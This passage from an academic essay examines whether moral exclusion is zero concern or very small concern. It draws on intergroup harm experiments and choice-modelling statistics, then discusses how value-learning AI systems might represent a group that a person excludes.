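| Supporters of a likely coalition partner | 11% | 29% |
| Supporters of a mainstream opponent | 17% | 33% |
| Supporters of the NPD | 49% | 85% |

The football fans harmed other fans of their own club as often as they harmed their historic rivals, so their harmful choices are weak evidence of hostility toward rivals. Some of these players probably wanted to win the game, and others may have misread the options. A third of contributors chose harm, which would have looked like hatred of the rival if there had been no same-club teams for comparison.

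The political results are clearer. Among contributors, 11 percent harmed supporters of their own party and 49 percent harmed NPD supporters. About six in ten students contributed when they faced NPD supporters, so roughly three in ten of all students in that condition chose harm. The stakes were real but small. In the football experiment, the researchers drew six of the 395 participants and paid only them.

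Harm jumps between the mainstream parties and the NPD, but the reported analysis can't show whether this marks a real boundary between categories. Weisel and Böhm also included the far-left party, The Left, but dropped it from the analysis because mainstream voters did not see it as morally opposed in the way the NPD was. Its supporters might have filled the gap. The Moral Expansiveness Scale has a similar gap just above its villains.

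The share of people who withheld help rose more steadily, from 15 to 29 to 33 to 85 percent. The two columns of the table don't match, so some people must have refused to help NPD supporters without being willing to hurt them. If each person put a single weight on an opponent's welfare, the columns would match, because anyone with a negative weight should both harm and withhold help.

### Indifference and hostility

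The researchers assigned students to the versions of the game at random, so the two columns should describe similar people. If so, about 49 percent of contributors would harm NPD supporters, 15 percent would help them for free, and the remaining 36 percent would do neither. By the same subtraction, the share who would do neither is 16 percent for a mainstream opponent and 4 percent for supporters of one's own party.

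These 36 percent are good candidates for a weight of zero, since helping would have cost them nothing. But some of them could be mildly hostile and avoid doing harm only because they would feel guilty, as people may when they choose who receives pain. Suppose the guilt feels as bad as losing €g. A player then harms the three opponents only if 60 times the size of the negative weight exceeds g. If g is 12, anyone with a weight between −0.2 and 0 would neither help nor harm them.

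*Negative and positive externalities in intergroup conflict* reports that people become less inclined to harm another group once they have had the opportunity to help it. This suggests that hostility also depends on the options available, and is not a fixed negative weight on the other group's welfare.

A model of indifference can't stretch to cover hostility. The hyperbola never falls below zero, and the first stage of a two-stage rule can only multiply a weight by one or zero. Neither can make someone pay to hurt another person. A model that can do so needs a separate term with the opposite sign, for example

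α = c × a(N) − h

In this formula, a(N) is the concern that comes from closeness, c is 1 if the person counts and 0 if not, and h is hostility. Someone who has never thought about a distant group may have c = 0 and h = 0, and so ignores it. Someone betrayed by a brother may have a(N) = 0.8 and h = 0.9, which gives −0.1, but he is still closely focused on his brother.

With a weight of −0.2, the chooser would pay $1 to prevent any gain above $5 and up to $20 to prevent a gain of $100. The amount a hostile person will pay therefore rises with the size of the other person's gain, whereas an indifferent person pays nothing however large the gain is.

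Averages can hide hostility toward a rival group. If half of a sample gives an opposing party a weight of 0.2 and the other half gives it −0.2, the average is zero, and the sample looks indifferent although no one in it is.

### Whether hostility lies at the far end of the curve

Romanowich and colleagues' experiment with disliked people suggested that people are not most hostile to those furthest from them, as they would be if hostility were simply what remains when concern has run out.

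Weisel and Böhm's results also suggest that hostility has causes other than social distance. The researchers chose football partly because fans of different clubs differ little in culture or class. Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 have perhaps the strongest historic rivalry in German football, but both clubs are in the Ruhr, and a Dortmund fan probably has more in common with a Schalke fan than with most other people in Germany. Yet contributors were nearly twice as likely to withhold help from a historic rival's fans as from fans of a club with no special rivalry.

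During the 2014 war in Gaza, Israelis and Palestinians each rated the other group about 35 points below their own on the evolution scale. *The enemy as animal* describes this as symmetric dehumanization in an unequal war. Less powerful groups can therefore also dehumanize, and living close together does not prevent it.

Hostility can also change much faster than social distance. Americans rated Arabs as less human immediately after the Boston bombings than they had two months earlier, though Arabs were no more distant from most Americans than before. The ratings had recovered six months later. Being worse off than a rival may also increase hostility. Weisel and Böhm cite an experiment in which players became more willing to harm the other team when their own team was worse off.

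A history of conflict is not enough on its own to make most people choose to harm a rival group. Weisel and Böhm describe another experiment with artificial teams in which players could at first help their own side only by hurting the other. Once a harmless option became available, most players used it.

Evidence from children suggests that the two motives develop separately. *The Ontogeny of the Motivation That Underlies In-Group Bias* reports that children favour their own group at preschool age but start trying to hurt another group only after they turn six. If hostility were the low end of the same curve of concern, children who already favoured insiders should not have needed further development to show it. But six-year-olds may simply be better at working out which choice in a game hurts the other side.

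## Telling no concern from very little concern in choice data

Someone who neither helps an outsider nor pays to harm one might give the outsider no weight, or a weight too small for the experiment to detect. Economists faced the same problem in studying how people choose trains, flights and jobs. In a typical choice experiment, participants pick between options that differ in attributes such as fare, journey time and crowding, and researchers estimate the weight of each attribute. Some participants choose as if the fare did not matter, which economists call attribute non-attendance. To count these people, researchers usually assumed that everyone either ignored the fare completely or gave it one standard weight.

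In *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013) argued that researchers can mistake people who care a little for people who don't care at all.

### Commuters who seemed to ignore the fare

The data came from three online surveys. In one, 368 British rail and bus commuters each made ten choices between three trips. In another, 996 British rail commuters each made eight choices. In the third, run by the airline LAN, 915 people each made ten choices between flights.

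For a single attribute, the standard model gives the probability of one person's answers as

q × P(answers, if the weight is 0) + (1 − q) × P(answers, if the weight is β)

Here q is the share of people who ignore the attribute and β is the weight everyone else gives it. The researcher estimates both from the answers. With six attributes, each either ignored or not, there are 2⁶ = 64 classes of people.

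This model classifies 44 percent of the commuters in the smallest survey as ignoring the fare. Taken literally, this means they would pay any price for a slightly shorter trip. More likely, some of them care a little about the fare, but the model allows only weights of zero and β. A commuter whose weight is a tenth of β fits neither well, but usually fits zero better.

Hess and colleagues then estimated the second weight instead of fixing it at zero. If 44 percent of commuters really ignored the fare, the second weight should have been close to zero, but it was about 7 percent of the first and clearly different from zero. The log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits, improved by 106 units with six extra parameters, when an improvement of about 6 would have been statistically significant.

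Their last model kept the zero class but let everyone else's weights vary smoothly along a lognormal distribution, which has many low values, a few very high ones, and none equal to zero. The table shows how the estimated share of people who ignore an attribute changed.

| Survey | Attribute | Share at zero if all other weights are equal | Share at zero if other weights vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail and bus commuters | Fare | 44% | 0% |
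| Rail and bus commuters | Crowding | 79% | 0% |
| Rail commuters | Fare | 39% | 16% |
| Rail commuters | Free wifi | 94% | 80% |
| Air travel | Fare | 25% | 9% |
| Air travel | Refund for unused tickets | 81% | 72% |

The shares fell most for things that nearly everyone cares about somewhat, and stayed high for wifi and refunds, which many travellers may have no use for. In all three surveys, the model with both a zero class and varying weights also fitted better than one with varying weights alone, so some people may still ignore some things entirely. Hess and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, in which a model with a smooth distribution treats a few people with a true zero as having very low weights.

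### Whether later work agreed

Yoo (2012) had raised the same worry, that ordinary differences in taste could look like ignoring an attribute, in *The confounding effects of consumer heterogeneity on model-based inference of attribute non-attendance*. The paper used simulated choosers, whose weights the researcher knows in advance.

Later studies of real choices mostly agree. Vij and Krueger (2017), in *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models*, analysed how people in the San Francisco Bay Area chose between ways of travelling, using a model that estimates the distribution of weights without assuming its shape. They found low but non-zero weights for time spent in vehicles, walking and cycling. Only waiting time had a group at zero, 23 percent of people, and they were there because the model did not allow anyone to like waiting. Without that restriction, the same people seemed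 willing to pay about $2 for an extra hour's wait. Vij and Krueger leave the analyst to judge whether that is plausible. If it isn't, the group probably did ignore waiting time.

Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, asked 404 health workers, half of them community health workers, to make seven choices between two jobs, with the option of staying in their current one. The estimated share of community health workers who ignored salary fell from 100 percent on the standard model to zero once the other weights could vary. The estimated share who ignored workload fell only from 83 to 68 percent, but the standard error on the lower estimate is large enough that the true figure could be anywhere from about 23 to 94 percent. The salary result is also odd because participants seemed to prefer below-average pay to average pay.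 Arora and colleagues suspect that some had misread the options.

Other studies have found that leaving out zero weights also distorts estimates. Yegoryan, Guhl and Paetz (2023), in *When Zeros Count*, compared five models on ten sets of consumer choices and found some non-attendance in all ten, even when the choices were simple or the stakes high. Rollins (2023), in *Investigating cost non‐attendance as a driver of inflated welfare estimates*, found that average willingness to pay was 17 times as high in a model with lognormal cost weights as in the same model with an added class whose cost weight is zero. Willingness to pay is the weight on a benefit divided by the weight on its cost, so a few cost weights near zero can greatly inflate the average.

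The warning has therefore held up for the size of the zero class, but it is not a reason to drop the class. Yet Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026), in *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, found that only 2 of 70 choice experiments in leading environmental economics journals between 2021 and 2025 had dealt seriously with non-attendance. They acknowledge that non-attendance is easy to confuse with differences in taste, and recommend a model that includes both when this is a concern. Their own two examples use a simpler model, with one class that gives every attribute its full weight and another that gives every attribute zero weight. The second class held about a quarter of people in one dataset and 45 percent in the other. But the model treats people in that class as choosing at random, so it could equally contain people who were answering carelessly.

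### How many choices it takes

The same models apply to concern for other people if each person's gain is treated as an attribute. When someone chooses between keeping $1 and letting a stranger have $100, the stranger's $100 is an attribute of the generous option, and its weight is α. Suppose that helping costs the chooser 1 and gives the other person B, and that the chance of helping is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(1 − αB))

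At α = 0, the chance of helping is 1 / (1 + e), or 26.9 percent, whatever B is. This help is given by mistake or on a whim. Vij and Krueger gave about as much noise to their simulated travellers, one in four of whom changed their choice because of the random part of the model.

The two-value model can mistake very little concern for none. Suppose it allows only weights of 0 and 0.5, and a participant whose real weight is 0.05 faces ten choices at B = 10. Her chance of helping is 38 percent each time, so she helps about four times. Four helpful choices out of ten are about 25 million times more probable at a weight of 0 than at 0.5, where she would help 98 percent of the time, so the model would confidently classify her as excluding the recipient.

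Now take a much smaller weight, α = 0.01. At B = 10, the exponent is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and the chance of helping is 1 / (1 + e^0.9), or 28.9 percent. At B = 100, the exponent is 0 and the chance is 50 percent. Write p₀ for the 26.9 percent expected without concern and p₁ for the chance with it. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level that detects the difference 80 percent of the time needs about this many choices:

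n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

| | B = 10 | B = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) | 0.381 | 0.420 |
| p₁ − p₀ | 0.0201 | 0.231 |
| Sum of the first two rows ÷ third row | 62.2 | 5.58 |
| Choices needed (the square) | About 3,900 | About 31 |

Raising the benefit tenfold cuts the number of choices needed to tell no concern from very little concern by a factor of more than 100. In the rice tasks with the Tsimane and the Bangladeshi villagers, the ratio of benefit to sacrifice went no higher than ten to one. The 200 villagers made 1,000 choices at that ratio about people on their lists, roughly a quarter of the number this calculation requires.

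Pooling many people's answers doesn't solve the problem, because the test then applies to their average weight. A group in which half have a weight of 0 and half have 0.02 would help almost exactly as often at B = 10 as a group in which everyone has 0.01.

The formula depends on α and B only through their product, so a weight of 0.001 at B = 100 is as hard to detect as a weight of 0.01 at B = 10. Both take about 3,900 choices. Hess and colleagues note a similar limit for fares, where a finding that people ignore an attribute applies only to the range of values in the survey.

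### Carelessness that looks like concern

The calculation assumes that the researcher already knows how often someone with no concern would help. In practice, this depends on how carefully people choose. A more general formula is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(1 − αB)))

A higher λ means fewer errors, and the earlier formula sets λ to 1. Someone with no concern and λ = 0.9 helps 28.9 percent of the time. Someone with α = 0.01 and λ = 1 helps exactly as often when B = 10, so no number of choices at B = 10 alone could distinguish them.

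Changing the benefit distinguishes the two people. The first helps 28.9 percent of the time at every B, while the second helps 50 percent of the time at B = 100 and almost always at B = 1,000. Researchers therefore have to estimate λ and α together from choices at several prices, which takes more data. If they measure the baseline with an equal number of choices in which the recipient gains nothing, the total number of choices needed rises from about 3,900 to about 15,600 at B = 10, and from 31 to about 140 at B = 100.

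Error rates may also differ between recipients. Participants may think hard about a friend but click through questions about a stranger they can't picture. If λ is 0.5 for the stranger, a participant with no concern helps 38 percent of the time. A researcher who assumes that λ is 1 would infer a weight of 0.05 from this. Repeated questions, and questions in which one option is plainly worse, help measure carelessness separately. Arora and colleagues left such questions out because their survey was already long.

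### Three statistical tools

As with fares, the researcher assumes that a share q of participants, the zero class, give the recipient no weight, and that the others' weights follow a smooth distribution. The researcher then checks whether this fits better than the smooth distribution alone. A better fit is evidence that more people have weights at or near zero than the smooth distribution allows for. But the estimated size of the zero class depends on the distribution the researcher chose for everyone else. A lognormal distribution doesn't allow negative weights, so people who dislike the recipient may end up in the zero class, as happened with the Bay Area travellers who seemed to like waiting.

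Assuming that concern weights follow a bell curve also causes trouble. *Some do and some don't* (2019) illustrates this with the Stroop task, in which people are slower to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. If people's delays follow a bell curve with an average of 50 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 30, about 5 percent of people must be faster when the colours clash. In the same way, a bell curve of concern weights with an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 implies that 16 percent of people are spiteful, even if nobody in the study ever did any harm.

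Better prediction can't always show whether a zero class belongs in the model, because a weight of zero and a tiny positive weight predict nearly the same choices. At B = 10, for example, the predicted rate of helping is 26.9 percent with a weight of 0 and 28.9 percent with a weight of 0.01.

A prior with a spike at zero puts the same idea in terms of probability. Before seeing the data, the researcher gives some probability, say one half, to a weight of exactly zero (the spike) and spreads the rest over other values (the slab). The answers then raise or lower the probability of the spike. This method can produce evidence for a weight of zero, whereas an ordinary significance test can only reject zero or fail to reject it. The method also corrects for a common bias, since *A Cautionary Note on Estimating Effect Size* shows that leaving out the possibility of no effect can lead researchers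 to overestimate effects.

The result depends on the slab, the prior over nonzero weights. Suppose someone faces 31 choices at B = 100 and helps 8 times, about what one would expect without concern. If the slab spreads evenly over weights from 0 to 1, these answers favour zero by about 230 to 1. If it covers only weights from 0 to 0.01, the same answers favour zero by just over 2 to 1. The answers are strong evidence against substantial concern but almost none against a weight of 0.0001. A researcher who reports a high probability of zero should therefore say which nonzero weights it was compared with.

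The spike also pulls the estimated weight towards zero, so an estimate near zero may come partly from the prior. A post on the blog Replication Index explains this effect in a similar method for combining studies.

A two-stage model separates considering someone from caring about them. If a is the chance that the chooser considers the recipient at all, the chance of helping is

a × p(α) + (1 − a) × p(0)

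where p(α) is the chance of helping with weight α. If people never help by mistake, p(0) is zero and the formula becomes a simple product. Considering a recipient 90 percent of the time and helping on 30 percent of those occasions gives the same 27 percent as considering them 30 percent of the time and helping on 90 percent. The helping rate at one price can't separate the two.

*Identifying Inattention and Active Choice in Incomplete Social Assistance Takeup* (2025), a study of an American food programme for mothers and young children, separates inattention from active choice by using variables that change attention but not preferences. For example, moving house forces a household to choose an electricity company, and an expired credit card forces a subscriber to decide whether to renew. In a study of helping, an experimenter could make participants type in how much the other person would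 gain before they choose. If they then help more, they had been overlooking that person. This assumes that typing in the sum doesn't also make people feel watched, which could make them more generous.

Without such a variable, a person who never thinks about a group looks the same as one who has thought about it and decided that it doesn't count. Asking people is not a reliable substitute. Hess (2014), in *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys*, notes that people who say they ignored an attribute have repeatedly been found to give it some weight. In *Attending to the reasons for attribute non-attendance in Choice Experiments*, some participants said they had ignored an attribute because it made no difference to them. Heidenreich, Watson and colleagues (2018), in *Decision heuristic or preference*, concluded that this was the main reason managers in Britain's National Health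 Service ignored attributes. But those managers were choosing between support services for staff with performance problems, which is quite different from deciding whether a person matters.

The Bay Area study's results suggest a first stage, although the study didn't assume one. About 64 percent of travellers hardly ever cycled. The predicted share of cycling among them was 0.1 percent, and changes in time or cost barely affected it. Vij and Krueger think these people did not consider cycling an option. Someone who has excluded a person from moral concern should be just as unresponsive to how much that person stands to gain.

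### An experiment that could decide

A better experiment would ask the same people about an excluded recipient and a merely distant one. Some weeks beforehand, participants would answer many questions, including which groups deserve no moral concern. They would then make choices affecting a member of a group they had excluded, a stranger from a group they had nothing against, and a friend. The first two recipients should be equally unfamiliar and needy, so that exclusion is the main difference.

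The benefit would then rise from 10 times the cost to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times. The next table uses the formula with λ = 1 to show how often different kinds of chooser would help.

| Chooser | B = 10 | B = 100 | B = 1,000 | B = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small weight (0.01) | 29% | 50% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Tiny weight (0.0001) | 27% | 27% | 29% | 50% |
| No concern (0) | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
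| Weight of 0.01, but considers the recipient only 40 percent of the time | 28% | 36% | 56% | 56% |
| Hostile (−0.01) | 25% | 12% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

The first two choosers eventually help if the benefit to the other person is large enough. The chooser who often overlooks the recipient levels off at helping 56 percent of the time, though a very large benefit might catch their attention and raise that rate. The hostile chooser helps less often as the benefit grows, so a study can distinguish hostility from indifference without offering an option to do harm.

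Including friends provides a check on the method, since nearly everyone should help them early on. Repeating questions about each recipient would show whether participants were equally careful about all three. With about 31 choices for each benefit level, each participant would make more than 370 choices, so it would make sense to split them over several sessions and vary the amounts to discourage repeated answers. One choice should be real and paid, because Hess and colleagues suspect that ignoring the cost is often an artefact of hypothetical surveys.

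Very large benefits also cause a problem, because Rachlin and Jones found that concern weights shrink as sums grow. A second series of choices could instead keep the recipient's gain fixed and lower the chooser's cost. As the cost approaches zero, an indifferent person's choices become close to a coin toss, so they would help more often, but no more than 50 percent of the time. Anyone who helps much more than half the time gives the recipient some weight.

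A participant who never helps, even when the recipient would gain 10,000 times what the participant gives up, might still place a weight below 0.0001 on the recipient's gain, so the pattern across participants would be more informative. If exclusion is the low end of a gradual decline, people should start helping the excluded recipient at many different ratios, some at 50 to one and others at 500 or 5,000. If it is a separate category, most people should either start at about the same ratio as they do for the distant stranger or never help, with hardly anyone in between. Some refusals will also be based on principle, as when people in an environmental survey ignored the cost because they refused to trade nature for money. Such a refusal would look like a weight of zero at every ratio, so the experimenters would need to ask the people who never helped what they thought they were refusing.

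## How a value-learning system should represent exclusion

The experiment just described would take hundreds of choices per person. A value-learning system, which infers what people value from their everyday choices, will usually observe only a few choices about any excluded group. It still has to represent how much the group counts. That representation matters most in situations the system has never encountered, where a tiny weight and a weight of zero can lead to opposite actions.

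### Weights built from principles

An early model of this kind of learning comes from Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*. They wanted to explain how a child could work out from a few examples how much the people around her care about one another, and they suggested that machines could learn values in the same way. In their model, a person values an outcome as

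U = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × Σ α × other person's welfare

where γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much other people count overall. No learner could estimate a separate α for everyone alive, so the model builds each one from a short list of principles:

α = attachment + the weights of all the principles that apply to that person

The six principles cover oneself, kin, one's in-group, direct reciprocity (for example, with friends and neighbours), indirect reciprocity (within a wider cooperative community) and all people. Their weights are positive and add up to 1, and γ is 1 minus the weight on oneself. Attachment, which can be negative, covers any feeling for a particular person that the principles don't explain.

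Suppose Dana gives a weight of 0.5 to herself, 0.25 to kin, 0.15 to her in-group, 0.05 to direct reciprocity, 0.04 to indirect reciprocity and 0.01 to all people. Because her weight on herself is 0.5, α equals the concern weight used in earlier sections.

| Person | Principles that apply | α |
|---|---|---|
| Sister | Kin, in-group, all people | 0.41 |
| Friend in her group | In-group, direct reciprocity, all people | 0.21 |
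| Stranger in her group | In-group, all people | 0.16 |
| Outsider | All people | 0.01 |

Dana's concern falls in steps because each principle either applies to a person or doesn't. Dana still gives the outsider some weight, and would give up $1 for the outsider to gain more than $100.

The learner infers the weights from choices. Suppose it sees Dana give up 1 unit of welfare so that her sister gains 5. With the weights above, and the amount of randomness that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assumed, Dana would do this 93 percent of the time. If the 0.25 weight on kin were on direct reciprocity instead, her sister's α would be 0.16 and Dana would do it 38 percent of the time. One such choice multiplies the odds of the first set of weights over the second by about 2.5, and three multiply them by about 15. The learner can then predict how Dana would treat a brother it has never seen.

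The learner also assumes that members of a group have similar weights, so each person's choices are evidence about the others' weights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated people in two groups, with 500 to 2,000 observed choices, mostly made by the learner's own relatives and group. The learner soon estimated its own group's weights accurately but remained very uncertain about the other group's.

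Choices among insiders can't show how much an outsider counts. The in-group and all-people principles both apply to every insider, so those choices reveal only the sum of the two weights. Dana's weights of 0.15 and 0.01 fit those choices exactly as well as 0.08 and 0.08 would. The outsider's price is $100 under the first pair of weights and $12.50 under the second. Until the learner sees a choice that affects an outsider, which pair it favors depends on its starting assumptions.

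### How a group loses nearly all its weight

A learner in this model adopts weights close to those of the people it values. A child attached to a parent who cares only about kin and the in-group will therefore grow up giving outsiders almost no weight.

Hatred of one person can do the same. The model adjusts the principles to fit the learner's feelings about individuals, by minimizing the squared gaps between the two. Suppose Dana gives each of ten outsiders a weight of 0.2 and then comes to hate one of them, with an attachment of −1. That person's weight is now −0.8. A single all-people weight has to fit all ten, and the best fit is the average:

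(9 × 0.2 − 0.8) ÷ 10 = 0.1

The nine others now have 0.1 each and the hated one has −0.9, so the next adjustment would give zero. The model keeps weights positive, so the process stops just above zero, but by then nine people who did nothing have lost nearly all their weight. Insiders lose nothing, because the in-group weight can rise to make up the difference. In the simulations, hatred of one cooperative outsider shifted the learner's weight from all people to the in-group.

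Affection for one outsider can weaken exclusion. When a quarter of each generation became attached to someone chosen at random, the impartial principles dominated after three generations. This took about ten generations when people mostly became attached to those they already met often. Separation can therefore preserve exclusion even when nobody defends it.

The model cannot represent a complete exclusion, since the all-people principle applies to everyone by definition. If Dana gave most foreigners 0.2 and one despised group nothing, a learner with a single all-people weight would estimate a value between the two and be wrong about both. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues thought people are naturally inclined to give others some weight, but they also warned that a machine with too much built-in structure may be unable to represent the moral views people hold.

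### Weights on kinds of people

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) applied the approach to real answers in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website that asks each visitor to judge 13 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The model describes every character by features such as "young", "old", "female" or "doctor", gives each feature a weight, and adds up the weights on each side of the dilemma.

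A group's shared weights helped the model predict individuals' answers. The researchers fitted it to eight of each visitor's answers and used it to predict the other five. Its accuracy improved as they added visitors, up to 128, while a version that treated each visitor separately did not improve.

The weights can be negative, so the model can represent a visitor who would prefer that a certain kind of person not be saved. But it can't represent one feature cancelling the rest. A low weight on "old" lowers the total for an old doctor but leaves the value of "doctor" intact. The prior for each group's weights also centres on zero, so if a kind of person rarely appeared in the dilemmas, its estimated weight would stay near zero for lack of evidence, and a reader could mistake that for lack of concern.

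*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) fitted later models to the same website's data. Its baseline model also adds up the values of the pedestrians on each side, and subtracts a penalty from a side that is crossing illegally. A fixed penalty lowers the claim of people who broke a rule, but enough pedestrians on their side can still outweigh it.

### What the 2025 and 2026 models add

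Some newer models apply a rule before weighing any factors. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with 20 Americans about which of two patients should get a kidney. Many used cut-offs. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and some considered time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years. Some thought a record of serious violent crime should count against a patient, while others called criminal records medically irrelevant or feared that using them would deepen existing bias.

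*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that can capture such rules. The model first edits each feature, for example by applying a cut-off or setting the feature to zero, and then combines the edited features into a choice. It predicted people's kidney allocation choices as well as or better than earlier models.

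Setting a feature to zero usually keeps it from counting against anyone, as when nearly all the interviewees said that race and religion should not count. But Cousins and colleagues also let one feature change how the model edits another, which makes exclusion possible. Suppose a model sets a patient's expected extra years of life and number of dependents to zero whenever the patient has committed a serious crime. Neither feature could then help that patient get the kidney, however many extra years or dependents they had. In an additive model, a crime might subtract ten points and each extra year add one, so the patient would get the kidney with an advantage of more than ten years.

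Other recent work still uses a weighted sum. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns what values such as sustainability mean in a given setting, and then how much each agent cares about each one. The weights apply to values rather than people, but the estimation problem is the same. The method was tested on simulated drivers in a road network modelled on Shanghai's. One driver gave sustainability no weight, but the system estimated its weight as 0.148, on a scale where the weights for all three values add up to 1. The learned model of that driver still took the same routes, because fast roads also tend to save fuel.

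If an outsider's welfare always rises and falls with an insider's, a value-learning system can't tell from a person's choices whether that person cares about the outsider. For example, someone who pays for a clean water supply for a whole valley may care about everyone in it or only about her own village. In simulations of firefighters, whose two values diverged more, the system estimated a true weight of zero as 0.002 or less.

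Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, sort a population into clusters and learn one set of weights for each. This avoids averaging people who exclude a group with people who don't, which would produce a moderate weight that nobody holds. But clustering can miss small minorities. In one test, 15 simulated firefighters had five different sets of weights, and in eight of ten runs the system found only four clusters. The system also converts every weight with a formula that never returns exactly zero. Both groups of researchers call for work on weights that depend on context or combine in non-linear ways, which a rule of exclusion would need.

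A weighted sum can imitate a strict ranking if the weights are far enough apart. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a set of 98 simulated moral dilemmas, ranks norms and gives each a weight large enough to outweigh all the lower ones together. With two norms, the weights are 200 and 1, so an improvement of 0.01 on the higher norm outweighs the largest possible improvement on the lower one.

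This works because each norm's score runs only from 0 to 1. The number of people has no such limit. If a system gave each insider a weight of 200 and each outsider a weight of 1, then 201 outsiders would outweigh one insider when everyone has the same amount at stake.

### One choice, three representations

Suppose Nadia lets a system spend money for her. The system has seen her refuse several small chances to help members of a group she believes poisoned her town's reservoir. It could represent those refusals in any of three ways.

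It could give group members a small weight, as if they were very distant strangers. The hyperbola fitted to the 2006 list of 100 people gives the millionth person

83 ÷ (1 + 0.052 × 1,000,000) ≈ $0.0016

when that person stands to gain $75. Dividing $75 by the unrounded amount gives about 47,000, so Nadia would give up $1 for any benefit above about $47,000.

It could instead use a gate, which removes group members before any weighing, so there is no such price, however large the benefit. Or the system could remain uncertain and assign a probability of one half each to the small weight and the gate. The expected weight is then half the small weight, and the price is $94,000.

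The table shows how much the system would spend for Nadia on each opportunity. If an opportunity costs $1, the system takes it when the figure is above $1.

| What the group gains | Small weight | Gate | Even uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for one person | $0.002 | $0 | $0.001 |
| $47,000 for one person | $1 | $0 | $0.50 |
| $1 million for one person | $21 | $0 | $11 |
| $100 each for 1,000 people | $2.10 | $0 | $1.10 |
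| $100 each for 1 million people | $2,100 | $0 | $1,100 |

The three are almost identical at ordinary stakes, so Nadia's refusals so far aren't enough to distinguish them. Their differences grow as the benefit gets larger or reaches more people.

The price of $47,000 is very uncertain, because it depends on the choice of curve and assumes that the weight doesn't shrink as the sums grow. The hyperbola also wouldn't give a million people the same weight. If they ranked from 1 million to 2 million on Nadia's list, gains of $100 each would be worth about $1,500 to her, not the $2,100 that equal weights imply. Treating an excluded person as a very distant stranger is also an assumption.

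The uncertain system can learn which answer is right, but only from large offers. Under the choice formula from the previous section, with the same amount of randomness, Nadia would refuse to spend $1 on a $100 benefit about 73 percent of the time with either the small weight or the gate. If the benefit were $94,000, she would refuse 27 percent of the time with the small weight and still 73 percent with the gate, so one refusal would multiply the odds of the gate over the small weight by 2.7. At $1 million, one refusal would be nearly conclusive evidence for the gate, provided she believed the offer. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggested that a learner might ask about ambiguous cases, and by this calculation it should ask about very large benefits.

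Suppose an inquiry finds that a factory, not the excluded group, poisoned the reservoir. If the system represents exclusion as a small weight, it has no record of why the weight is small, so the finding changes nothing until Nadia starts choosing differently. If the system uses a gate, the effect depends on the rule it stored. The rule "exclude this group" keeps the group excluded, but under "exclude whoever poisoned the reservoir", the gate opens at once and group members get the same price as other distant strangers, $47,000.

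The uncertain system can adjust partially. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that any exclusion is based on the story about the reservoir, the probability of a gate falls from 50 percent to 10 percent, and the price falls from $94,000 to about $52,000.

Nadia may not react this way, because the story could have been an excuse for a dislike she already had. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give the example of a father with homophobic views who learns that his own child is gay. He might come to value gay people more, make an exception for his child, or love his child less. The system should therefore ask Nadia what she now thinks before it opens or closes anything for her.

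### Priors that no evidence can change

A Bayesian learner multiplies the prior probability of each possible weight by how well that weight predicts the observed choices. If every positive weight has a prior of zero, the product for each of them is zero, whatever Nadia does.

Suppose Nadia spends $1 to give a group member $100 ten times in a row. With a weight of 0.05 on the member's gain, she would help 98 percent of the time. With no concern, she would help 27 percent of the time. The ten gifts are therefore about 420,000 times more probable under the positive weight, and a learner that had given this weight a prior of 1 in 10,000 would favour it by about 42 to 1. A learner with a prior of zero could only treat the gifts as mistakes. If it also estimated how careless Nadia is, it would rate her as very careless and predict her other choices less accurately.

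A prior that rules out zero, as the positive weights in several of these models do, is a milder mistake. If someone truly excludes a group, the learner can keep lowering its estimate towards zero, and its predictions will be nearly right except when the benefit is enormous. The model of drivers' values rules out negative weights, because it assumes that agents are at worst indifferent to a value. A system that made the same assumption about people would treat someone who would pay to harm a rival as merely indifferent. A designer might still prefer this assumption, to keep the system from acting on hatred.

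A value-learning system can stop receiving evidence about a group even if it is still able to revise the weight it gives that group. The system that sorts a society into clusters asks people to compare examples of behaviour its current policies produce. A policy that ignored a group would seldom produce two examples that differed mainly in how well the group fared, so the system would seldom ask the question that could correct the policy. Designers could prevent this by reserving some questions for people the system currently gives little or no weight.

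### When the excluded also use the system

Nadia may decide how to spend her own money, but the situation is different if the same system also serves members of the group, as a hospital's or city's system would.

Suppose Tomas, a group member, asks the system to choose between a treatment worth $500 to him and one worth $100, and nobody else is affected. If the system has copied Nadia's small weight, it still picks the better treatment, because multiplying both benefits by the same positive number doesn't change their order. If it has copied her gate, both treatments are worth zero and it has no reason to prefer either. But even with a small weight of 1 in 47,000, the system would pick the better treatment only 50.2 percent of the time if its choices are as random as those in the formula above.

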